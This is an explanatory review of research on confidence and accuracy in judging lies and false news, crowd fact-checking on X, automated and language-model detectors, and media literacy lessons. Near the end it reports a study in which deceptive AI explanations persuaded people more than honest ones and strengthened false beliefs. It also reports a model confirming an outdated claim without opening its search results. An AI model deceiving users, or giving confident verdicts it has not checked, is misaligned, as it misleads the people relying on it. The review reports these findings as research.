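Researchers ask whether confident people judge more accurately than less confident ones, whether each person is right more often on the items they feel surer about, and whether people know how their accuracy compares with other people's. The answers to these questions can differ. In this invented example, three people each judge 100 statements and say whether they are 60 or 90 percent sure of each verdict.

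| | Right when 60% sure | Right when 90% sure | Average confidence | Right overall | Rank they give themselves | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 48 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 66% | 66% | 3rd | Joint 1st |
| Noor | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75% | 60% | 2nd | 3rd |
| Olaf | 10 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 84% | 66% | 1st | Joint 1st |

Across the three people, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, because the least and most confident are equally accurate. Yet each person is right more often when they feel surer. Maria is perfectly calibrated but wrongly ranks herself last. Noor and Olaf are overconfident, since only 70 percent of their "90 percent" verdicts are right.

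### Confidence in judging lies

In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy in detecting lies, which could be due to chance. With a correlation that small, the more confident of two randomly chosen judges would be the more accurate one about 51 percent of the time.

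The correlation between confidence and accuracy could hardly have been large, because judges differ so little in skill. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, found no individual differences in lie detection. Suppose judges' real skill has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the upper end of the estimate from the study of 19,348 judgments. On a test of 16 statements, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 12 points. If judges knew their own skill exactly, the correlation between their confidence and their scores would still be only about 0.16.

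The near-zero correlation between confidence and accuracy across judges does not show whether each judge is more accurate when more confident. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* argues that researchers overlooked this question because they correlated each judge's average confidence with the judge's share of correct verdicts. In its comparison of individual verdicts, those made with high confidence were more accurate than those made with low confidence.

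Signal detection theory predicts that people are more accurate when they are more confident. A statement that seems very honest or very dishonest is far from the judge's threshold for calling it a lie, so the judge feels sure. Such statements are also the easiest to classify correctly. If half of the items are false, the judge has no bias, and confidence depends only on the distance from the threshold, then how closely confidence tracks accuracy depends on how well the judge tells truths from lies.

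| | Right on the least sure fifth of items | Right on the surest fifth of items |
|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of lies (d' = 0.24) | 51% | 60% |
| Typical judge of headlines (d' = 0.9) | 53% | 84% |

Under these assumptions, the manager would do better to act only on the judgments she is most confident about, but four in ten of those would still be wrong.

A low correlation between confidence and accuracy can hide good calibration, even when researchers calculate it verdict by verdict. *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*, a paper on eyewitnesses, points out that the correlation depends heavily on how people spread their answers over the confidence scale. A perfectly calibrated judge who is 50 percent sure of half the verdicts and 60 percent sure of the rest gets a correlation of only 0.10, compared with 0.58 for one who is 50 percent sure of half and completely sure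 of the rest.

When adults judged whether children were lying, their more confident judgments tended to be slightly more accurate. Gongola, Scurich and Quas found this by pooling 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged statements by 1,858 children. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* quotes their advice not to treat confidence as a strong sign of accuracy, because the relationship is "meager at best".

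DePaulo and colleagues found that judges tended to be more confident when they saw a message as truthful, whether or not it was, so a judge who falls for a lie may feel surer than one who rightly doubts it. Judges were somewhat more confident about actual truths than about actual lies, but this may only be because they believe truths more often than lies. Judges who had a closer relationship with the sender were also more confident.

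### Police officers and confessions

An investigator who feels sure that a suspect is guilty may stop looking for other explanations. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, tested whether investigators can recognize a false confession. Male inmates of a Massachusetts prison each gave a true confession to the crime that had put them there and made up a confession to another inmate's crime. The researchers played a tape of ten of the men, five confessing truthfully and five falsely, to 61 students and 57 investigators with an average of 11 years' experience.

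The investigators believed 67 percent of the false confessions, and the students believed 46 percent. The investigators might have done badly because they expected nearly all confessions to be true, so in a second experiment the researchers told 21 new students and 20 new investigators that half the confessions were false.

| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, first experiment | 58.8% | 48.3% |
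| Confidence (1 to 10), first experiment | 6.21 | 7.35 |
| Correct verdicts, second experiment | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 10), second experiment | 5.74 | 7.03 |

The information removed the investigators' bias towards belief, but they still did no better than chance. They were clearly more confident than the students in both experiments, although the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant in the second.

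In the first experiment, confidence and accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.23). Most of this correlation probably comes from combining the two groups. Investigators were more confident and less accurate than students, and a rough calculation suggests that this difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. Within each group, the correlation was probably weak.

People did not seem to notice when the task became harder. Those who only heard the confessions were right 59 percent of the time, while those who also saw the men were right 48 percent of the time, yet the two groups were about equally confident. More experienced investigators were less accurate (a correlation of −0.26 between experience and accuracy) but no less confident. In an earlier experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, people trained in the Reid technique, an American interrogation method, were less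 accurate and more confident than untrained people.

The study used only ten confessors, so its accuracy figures could change considerably if the investigators judged other men. The inmates also had little at stake, unlike suspects. The finding about confidence is better supported, because Meissner and Kassin also found in 2002 that detectives judging denials were more confident than students but no more accurate.

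### Confidence in single headlines

People judging news have more information to go on than people judging whether someone is lying, and their confidence is a better guide to their accuracy. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) showed 500 Americans 140 recent headlines, half of them false. Participants judged each headline true or false and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They correctly judged about 79 percent of the true headlines and 81 percent of the false ones.

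The researchers then measured how much of the information behind people's verdicts also showed up in their confidence. They calculated the d' that each person's confidence ratings would imply if the ratings used all of that information, and divided it by the d' of the person's verdicts. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings make full use of the information. The average was 0.86, and it differed little by age, education, sex or party. The ratio doesn't show whether people are too sure overall, because someone who raised every rating by the same amount would still be surer about the right answers than about the wrong ones.

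For *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation*, Geers, Fischer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,191 Americans 12 times over six months about widely shared political news. People on the left and the right generally knew how well they told true from false. But when news challenged people's views, confidence matched accuracy much less closely among Republicans and conservatives than among Democrats and liberals. Dobbs and colleagues found no such weakness, and Republicans did slightly better on a set of headlines balanced between the parties. The two studies used different headlines, so the political difference is less certain than the general finding that people are more confident when they are right.

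A person's general confidence differs from their confidence in a particular judgment. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, participants first saw six images so blurred that they could only guess what each showed, then estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates were unrelated to their scores (correlation −0.02), so a high estimate reflected confidence rather than skill. They then judged 20 headlines and rated how sure they were of each judgment.

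In two samples of 503 and 498 people, participants judged headlines more accurately when they felt surer of their answer, mainly because they recognized true headlines more often. People who were more confident in general judged headlines worse, but only in the first sample. Readers therefore have reason to trust an unusually strong feeling about one headline, but not a general belief that they are hard to fool.

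### How readers rank themselves

People often overrate their ability to recognize false news. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,285 Americans around the 2018 elections. After rating 12 headlines, participants ranked their ability to recognize made-up news against that of other Americans, from 1 (worse than 99 percent of people) to 100 (better than 99 percent). The average self-ranking was 69. Nearly three in four participants ranked themselves too high. On average, participants placed themselves 22 points above their actual rank, and about one in five did so by 50 points or more. The correlation between self-ranking and actual rank was 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other.

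In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy found that on easy tasks people tend to underestimate their own score but wrongly think they did better than others. On difficult tasks they tend to overestimate their score but think they did worse than others. If judging headlines feels easy, people may rank themselves too high partly because they don't realize that others find it easy too.

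Lyons and colleagues also had records of the websites that some participants visited after the survey. In the first survey, about 7 percent visited at least one site known for false news. The most overconfident people (at the 95th percentile) were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than the least overconfident (at the 5th). Overconfidence was not linked to visits to mainstream news sites. In the second survey, which had records for only 767 people, overconfidence was not significantly linked to visits to either kind of site.

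Overconfidence in this study is a person's self-ranking minus their actual rank, so people can score high just by judging headlines badly. When the researchers entered self-ranking and actual rank separately, only actual rank significantly predicted visits. They caution that they measured self-ranking less precisely, with two questions, which could hide a real effect. The causation could also be reversed, since regular readers of false news may come to trust their own judgment because the stories seem familiar.

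Neuroscience News' *Who Falls for Fake News?* describes a larger international study in which researchers including Hyunjin Koo and Yara Kyrychenko had 66,242 people in 24 countries sort headlines into real and fake and rate their own ability to do so. People who rated themselves higher generally did better. This is consistent with the weak correlations in the American surveys, because even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant in so large a sample.

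The study also shows that higher-scoring groups did not always judge their own ability more accurately. Members of Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, scored lowest but judged their ability most accurately. Women scored slightly lower than men but knew their ability better. People with more education scored higher but overestimated themselves. Among extreme conservatives, self-ratings had little relation to actual skill.

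People may describe themselves more accurately when researchers don't ask for a single ranking. *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* presents a 15-item questionnaire whose scores correlated at 0.52 to 0.64 with measured ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Whether the worst judges are the most overconfident

Lyons and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring quarter of participants put themselves at about the 63rd percentile, and the highest-scoring quarter at the 74th. The worst judges overrated themselves by about 50 percentile points, while the best underrated themselves. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning had described this pattern, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect, in other skills in 1999. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice their mistakes.

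Critics reply that the same pattern can appear even when low scorers judge their own ability as accurately as other people judge theirs. A test of twelve headlines is noisy, so the bottom quarter includes some people who were unlucky. The group's real skill is therefore closer to the average than its scores, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

If everyone knew their real rank exactly, and test scores had a correlation of 0.7 with real skill, the bottom quarter of scorers would average about the 12th percentile on the test but about the 24th in real skill. They would seem to overrate themselves by 12 points, and the top quarter would seem to underrate themselves by as much, even though everyone had judged their rank correctly. If everyone instead rated themselves somewhat too high, the gap would grow at the bottom and shrink at the top.

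This objection applies to only part of the American result. Luck raises some people's scores and lowers others', but it can't move the average self-ranking from 50 to 69. Noise doesn't explain the weak link between self-ranking and skill either. Under the same assumption about the test, allowing for the imprecision of the two self-ranking questions would raise the correlation only from 0.10 to about 0.16.

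The claim that bad judges are especially unaware of their mistakes has much weaker support. When Dobbs and colleagues measured skill on half of the headlines and insight on the other half, insight was about the same in every quarter of participants, from least to most accurate. Their first analysis had found the best insight in the least accurate quarter, judged by the ratio of confidence to skill, but this too was an effect of noise. Bad luck lowers a person's measured skill, and dividing by a smaller number makes the ratio larger. However, the researchers asked about confidence in each answer, and a person may sense which answers are shaky without knowing how other people did.

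Lyons and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the effect in general. Recent work on other tasks suggests that poor self-knowledge, a general tendency to overrate oneself, and statistical noise each contribute to it.

### Why mistakes rarely lower confidence

People seldom find out which of their judgments were wrong. Someone who believes a lie may never hear the truth, and someone who doubts an honest person may avoid them and never learn of the mistake. An average laboratory judge who heard 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, would make about 400 mistakes. If the judge discovered one mistake in 20, they would know of only 20 and could easily believe they were right 98 percent of the time, when the real figure is 60 percent.

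An investigator who wrongly disbelieves a suspect's denial may keep questioning until the suspect confesses, then take the confession as proof that the disbelief was right. Kassin and colleagues describe a 1989 case in which five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park, and juries convicted them based on their confessions. The investigators received no correction until thirteen years later, when another man confessed and DNA from the scene supported his account.

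Better feedback might make people less sure of themselves even if it doesn't make them more accurate. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) showed forecasters the actual inflation rate after they had predicted it. The forecasters became less overconfident and stayed that way after the feedback stopped. Giving similar feedback to people judging lies would first require someone to establish the truth.

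Feedback does not always correct overconfidence. Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* reports on 3,388 competitive chess players in 22 countries, many of whom overestimated their ability even though their ratings gave them constant feedback. Poor feedback helps explain why people stay confident in their judgments of lies and news, but they may also protect a flattering view of themselves despite the evidence.

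## Whether human limits make the case for automated detection

People who read that humans are poor judges of lies often conclude that society needs machines to do the job. That conclusion depends on four premises: unaided people judge badly, no human method can handle the number of statements that need judging, machines are more accurate than people on new cases, and people use the machines' answers well. The evidence for each premise differs between lies and news.

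### How badly people do without help

The claim that people are poor at telling truth from falsehood is strongest for strangers' lies, where unaided judges are right about 54 percent of the time. It is weaker for headlines, which American participants judged correctly 68 percent of the time across 31 experiments. A news detector must therefore be much more accurate than a lie detector to outperform people.

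Both figures are for quick judgments by people who couldn't check anything, but in daily life people often can. An employer, for example, can phone a job applicant's previous manager instead of relying on whether the applicant sounds honest. The case for automated detection is strongest when a decision can't wait and there is nothing to check, but that is also when a machine has the least information to work with.

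### Methods that need an expert for every item

Some human methods do better than unaided judgment. Trained coders who score transcripts are right about 70 percent of the time, but someone has to conduct each interview and score each statement. If a coder needs half an hour per transcript, an insurer with 10,000 claims a month would need about 30 full-time coders. Judging a statement only by how detailed it is takes much less time, but the method's advantage shrank when other researchers repeated the test. The premise that human methods can't handle large numbers of statements is therefore mostly right for lies.

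Pfänder and Altay say that professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the production of false news, but that large numbers of ordinary readers can. They cite research in which even small groups of laypeople performed as well as fact-checkers.

### When many judgments are better than one

*(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) traces the idea to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently, then as the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right when each voter is right more often than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong when each is wrong more often than right. The table shows how often a majority would be right if people judged independently.

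| Item | One person | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline that 68% of people judge correctly | 68% | 90% | Over 99% |
| Statement that 54% of people judge correctly | 54% | 61% | 79% |
| Convincing lie that 40% of people see through | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Few statements are like those in the middle row, where pooling looks promising for lies. The average of 54 percent combines liars whom nearly everyone sees through with liars whom most people believe. Adding judges measures more precisely how honest the sender seems, but many honest people seem dishonest. Pooling helps when most individuals already see through the lies. In the study of real high-stakes lies, single observers were right about 70 percent of the time, and their consensus was right for 92 percent of the videos.

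Majority voting works when individuals are more accurate than chance and their errors are not highly correlated, but people's judgments in real settings often influence one another (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). A bias that everyone shares is just as damaging. For example, sports bettors' predictions err in the same direction, so averaging them may not help (*When is a crowd wise?*, 2014).

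Pooling people's judgments works better for news than for lies. Individual readers are more accurate to begin with, and they know different things. One may have read the court ruling that a headline describes, while another recognizes the photograph from an older story. They can also examine the same public item and post links to sources, whereas a tenant's excuse for late rent usually reaches only the landlord. Still, readers share some errors. They lean towards believing new headlines that nobody has fact-checked, and supporters of the same party tend to doubt the same unwelcome stories.

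### Crowd fact-checking on X

The largest test of crowd fact-checking is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. It began in the United States in 2021 as Birdwatch and expanded worldwide in November 2022, according to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025). Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful.

According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), X shows a note publicly only if it gets good ratings from a diverse set of users, so that their politics doesn't predict the ratings. A thousand approvals from one political camp would not be enough. This rule directly addresses the problem of shared bias.

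Community Notes seem accurate where experts have checked them, but few are ever shown. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) follows 437,396 notes and their 35 million ratings up to July 2024. Only 10 percent of the notes ever appeared under a post, and 30 percent of those later disappeared, leaving about 7 percent on display.

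According to research cited in *Needs More Ratings*, notes have also historically come late, after a post has received about 80 percent of its engagement, and X never shows a note on 91 percent of the posts that have at least one proposed. In a sample of 2,250 posts, those that were harder to fact-check were less likely to get a note (*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026)). Small languages do worst, and in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, raters had found none of the notes helpful (*Community Notes* (2025)).

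These gaps come from the difficulty of getting enough agreement on the right notes early enough, not from a shortage of volunteers. Going by figures in *Fact-check?* (2026), X's data release of October 1, 2026 contained about 877,000 notes from that year, with about 50 ratings each, or nearly 44 million ratings in nine months.

X has let outside users run AI writers for Community Notes since July 2025, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that these writers add speed and increase the number of notes that X displays. Human volunteers still rate the notes. Crowds can handle large volumes of news, but they are slow and tend to leave the hardest claims unanswered. Those gaps are an argument for machine assistance, but not for letting a machine give the verdict.

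### Classifiers trained to detect lies

To build an automated lie detector for text, researchers collect statements, label each one true or false, and convert the words into numbers, such as how often each word occurs. A program then finds the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups and uses it to classify other statements.

Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on automated deception detection. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 models and pooled the results of 3,653 of those models. If half of the statements are lies, the average model is right 74.4 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4). That is about 20 points better than unaided people, but within the 70 to 75 percent range that the researchers suspect is a ceiling for both trained coders and machines.

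Machines also do better than people when both judge the same material. Loconte and colleagues summarize an earlier study of interview transcripts in which lay judges were right 55 percent of the time, expert judges 59 percent, and trained classifiers 69 to 77 percent. But the classifiers had learned from labeled examples of the same kind of interview, and a police officer or insurer who meets a new kind of statement has no such examples.

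Poor data make the 74.4 percent figure hard to interpret. Only 12 percent of the reports used tasks in which researchers could verify what each person said, such as describing a video. In another 38 percent, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check whether they did so throughout. In 26 percent, researchers inferred which statements were lies from other signs, such as a court's decision or the opinions of human raters. A program trained on raters' opinions learns what people think lying looks like, which doesn't help it find actual lies. About a quarter of the reports also used the hotel reviews in which the honest and invented texts came from different groups of writers.

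The case for automated detection depends on how well models judge new statements, but researchers tested only 24 percent of the models on a different set of statements from the one used for training. Those models lost up to 4.7 points on average. Individual losses can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which a model that successfully detected false opinions fell to chance on false statements about people's plans.

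More sophisticated programs have hardly improved accuracy. Programs that represented the meaning of text with numerical vectors, called embeddings, did 1.5 points better than those that used simple linguistic counts. Transformer language models, which researchers often train further on examples of lies, did 3.5 points better than traditional statistical models. Large language models such as GPT-4.5, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse. However, only 12 of the pooled reports tested large language models, and the search for studies ended in March 2025.

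### Newer language models as judges of lies

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four newer language models on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models judged each statement using each of seven theories of deception. In half of the trials, they could also consult passages from publications on the theory. Of the 39,200 judgments, 54.6 percent were correct, almost exactly the human average. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

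Changing the theory barely affected accuracy, which ranged from 51 to 59 percent, but it had a much larger effect on how often the models judged statements to be true. Models guided by the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, classified 32 percent of statements as true, while those guided by Levine's own truth-default theory classified 88 percent as true. The instructions for such a system can therefore change how many people it labels as liars without making it better at detecting lies.

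Results also depended on the kind of statement. In one set of cheating interviews, accuracy varied by more than 40 points across theories, and some combinations did much worse than guessing. Markowitz and Levine also describe their earlier test of a Gemini model, which tended to judge opinions about friends as true and statements in cheating interrogations as lies.

Models and people give similar reasons for their verdicts. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), models treat specific detail as a sign of honesty and vagueness as a sign of lying, and rely on hesitation and filler words. They therefore misjudge honest people who remember an event poorly. Asking the models to explain their reasoning lowered their accuracy on court transcripts.

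Markowitz and Levine report that automated detection in earlier studies was nearly 80 percent accurate on court transcripts but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, which may detect more. But even a perfect detector can find only the differences between truths and lies that exist in the text, and a mostly true lie contains very few.

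### Checking news by style and by evidence

A program can judge a news story by its style or by comparing its claims with other sources. A style-based program learns which features, such as emotional wording, are more common in the false stories in its training data. Suppose a newspaper reports that a council voted 7 to 4 to close a library, and someone changes the report to say that it voted 7 to 4 against closing it. The style is the same, so the program would classify both versions the same way. It would also wrongly flag a true story in a sensational tabloid. Style is even less useful now that language models can write false news in the style of a careful newspaper.

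A program that checks evidence would look for the council's minutes. Its accuracy depends on whether good evidence exists and whether the program finds it and uses it properly.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 language models reproduced the fact-checking organization PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six grades, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each grade, this measure combines the share of the model's verdicts that match PolitiFact's with the share of PolitiFact's verdicts that the model reproduces. It then averages the results over the six grades, and a perfect model scores 1.

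Models that relied on memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions that reasoned at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and rarely cited sources. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best model scored 0.90.

To get that last score, the models mostly had to match a claim to an answer that a professional had already given. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the models received six summaries, the one for the claim in question was among them 98 percent of the time. GPT-4o's search version also cited the original PolitiFact article in 46 percent of its answers. The study shows that a language model can deliver existing fact-checks to many more people, which is useful because old rumors often return. It doesn't show how well models judge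 a rumor that nobody has checked, and DeVerna and colleagues note that they didn't test breaking news.

Other results show the value of evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system of small language models that searches the live web. The system judged 76.4 percent of claims correctly on a standard test, compared with 53.2 percent for GPT-4o without evidence.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models to judge claims about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Models were right 46 to 58 percent of the time from memory and 77 to 98 percent with web search, excluding cases where they chose to answer "cannot verify". Despite having that option, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, gave 345 definite verdicts from memory, and 153 of them were wrong.

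Models still made these errors when they could search, because they often didn't open the pages they found. For example, Luna searched PayPal's website, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Across the models, 6.4 percent of answers based only on search-result extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent when a model opened a page and cited it. One open model accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page, and none when the researchers gave it the page.

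These tests used different claims from the headline experiments, and none had readers judge the same claims, so we can't tell from them by how many points machines beat people. The results suggest that a machine with search will often do better than a reader without search when reliable sources have already covered a claim. The machine is weakest in the first hours of a story, when those sources don't yet exist and a false post spreads most.

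### What a 75 percent detector would do

A detector at the upper end of the supposed ceiling would be right 75 percent of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate on true and false statements, and a company uses it to screen 2,000 statements, of which 5 percent are false.

| | Detector says "false" | Detector says "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| True statements | 475 | 1,425 | 1,900 |
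| Total | 550 | 1,450 | 2,000 |

Only 75 of the 550 alarms, about 14 percent, are correct. A person who believed all 2,000 statements would be right 95 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the detector. The detector would have to be 95 percent accurate for even half of its alarms to be correct.

Classifiers could in principle adjust for the rarity of lies, but existing ones do so poorly. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90 percent of items belong to one class, the average model is right 83.6 percent of the time, whereas always choosing the larger class would be right 90 percent of the time.

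The company could also set the detector to raise an alarm only when the signs are strong. Under the signal detection model, if the detector had the same skill and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of true statements, it would make 19 false accusations instead of 475, but it would catch only about 16 of the 100 false statements. About half of its alarms would be correct, which is far too few to justify punishing anyone on an alarm alone.

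The original 550 alarms could still be useful as a list of things to check, because they contain three quarters of the false statements in just over a quarter of the material. A reviewer who can establish the facts would save a lot of work. This suits news or insurance documents better than conversation, because the reviewer has records to consult. A reviewer without independent evidence would only add another weak judgment.

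### How people use a machine's answer

Even an accurate detector helps people only if they follow its correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. In the experiment with a fictitious lie detector, Loconte and colleagues told some participants that the detector was 89 percent accurate, which was close to its actual accuracy. They measured performance as the chance that a random truth is rated more honest than a random lie. The detector alone scored 0.90, while the people who saw its verdicts and made the final decision scored 0.76.

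Most of the loss seems to come from reluctance to accuse. On a 100-point scale, participants moved the accurate detector's accusations an average of 17 points towards "truthful", but moved its verdicts of honesty only 3 points towards "lie". They also departed further from more confident verdicts, partly because a rating near the end of the scale leaves more room to move away from it.

Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier study with an even worse result. Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere found that a classifier was right 69 percent of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its judgments.

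People don't always resist accusations. In another experiment they summarize, some participants could choose whether to see an algorithm's verdict. Those who asked for it were more likely to follow an accusation than those who saw it without asking. People who buy a commercial lie detector would also have chosen to consult it, so they might accept too many of its false accusations.

Fu and Hanaki (2026), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article a person had written and then gave them advice. The students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2025, students relied more on language experts than on ChatGPT. Their estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice, whoever gave it. Because the task was to judge authorship, the study doesn't show how well machines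 help people find falsehoods.

Bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. DeVerna and colleagues cite *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) as evidence that inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging headlines. AI feedback can also be deliberately deceptive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), nearly 1,200 Americans rated 20 statements, received feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones and could strengthen belief in false claims.

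One way to limit these problems is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a method in which a person and a machine judge independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the people are. If people detect lies with 54 percent accuracy, a classifier does so with 74 percent, and their errors are independent, the combination is right about 66 percent of the time, which is worse than the classifier alone. For news, with people at 68 percent and a machine at 76, the combination reaches about 79 percent, better than either.

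### What happens when the assistant is gone

People who often rely on a machine may lose some of their own skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied this with 67 British and American participants over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged four news headlines with pictures, half of them fake. They then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, before judging it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

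The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by 21 points on the items they discussed with it. On the new items they judged afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the decline was on fake items. On items they judged at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

If participants had lost a lasting skill, their performance should also have clearly declined at the start of later sessions. Rani and colleagues accept that short-term dependence or tiredness right after using the chatbot may explain part of the larger decline. They had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, so the decline could also come from boredom with repeated sessions or harder items in the later weeks.

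The 21-point gain is probably too high as well, because the researchers removed the 6 of their 55 news items that the chatbot's system had classified wrongly. Participants therefore discussed only items on which it had been right. They showed no improvement at the start of later sessions, which is good evidence that talking to a usually correct chatbot didn't teach them to judge news themselves. The evidence that it made them worse at this is much weaker.

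The chatbot's conversational strategy may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to recognize fake items better without help afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though they did slightly worse while using it. That would fit the idea that people learn more when they have to work out the answer. But the researchers tested about 20 strategies, and chance alone would produce about one correlation this strong in that many tests.

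## Whether human limits make the case for media literacy teaching

The other common conclusion is that people should learn to judge the news for themselves. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that New Jersey was the first US state to require media literacy lessons from kindergarten onwards, and that Finland has long taught the subject in schools. The argument for such lessons has four premises: people believe falsehoods because they lack a skill; teachers can teach that skill; the lessons make people better at telling true from false, not just more doubtful; and the gain lasts and carries over to everyday reading.

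### Whether people lack the skill

Pfänder and Altay doubt the first premise. Participants in their collection clearly rated true news above false news, so they argue that most people can already spot the kind of false news that fact-checkers cover. They suggest working instead on people's motivation or on the settings in which people come across news.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Paying people for correct answers made them better at telling true headlines from false ones, without changing their overall tendency to call headlines true or false. Some errors must therefore come from a lack of effort rather than from not knowing how to judge a headline. This fits the evidence that people judge headlines worse when they are hurried.

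*A concerning finding* (Dolan, 2024) describes two surveys of about 2,400 Americans. People who knew more about how news works were generally better at judging a source's credibility. Among strong partisans, however, those who knew more were more likely to believe fake news. These are correlations, so they don't show that media literacy lessons would have the same effect.

The premise that people need teaching is more plausible where they lack basic knowledge. In the Indian state of Bihar, 55 percent of the teenagers in a comparison group surveyed by Amar and colleagues believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. A science lesson might correct that belief, but paying closer attention wouldn't.

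### How belief in false news can fall without better judgment

A lesson can lower belief in false news by making people better at telling it from true news or by making them more suspicious of all news. Suppose a typical headline reader, with a d' of 0.9 and no bias, takes a lesson that only adds suspicion, raising the reader's threshold for answering "true" by 0.3 standard deviations.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
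|---|---|---|
| False headlines believed | 33% | 23% |
| True headlines believed | 67% | 56% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | +0.3 |

A media literacy lesson could make a reader doubt more headlines, both true and false, without making the reader better at telling them apart. A researcher who tested only false headlines might then report that the lesson cut belief in them by 30 percent. But among 1,000 headlines, 50 of them false, the reader would believe about 5 fewer false ones and doubt about 108 more true ones.

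*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* cites experiments in which suspicious people got better at recognizing lies but worse at recognizing truths, and warns that media literacy courses could have the same effect on news readers.

Many studies of psychological inoculation can't rule out that it makes people doubt true information as well as false. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that 31 reported how credible participants thought false information was, and 26 did so for true information. Only 12 reported how well participants told the two apart.

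### Lists of tips

The simplest lesson is a list of tips, such as checking the web address and looking for other reports of the same event. The list takes a few minutes at most to read. A well-known example is Facebook's "10 Tips to Spot Fake News".

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested tips on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Some posts gave tips for spotting fake news, and others for spotting biased news. Participants then rated three true and two false claims from 1 to 4.

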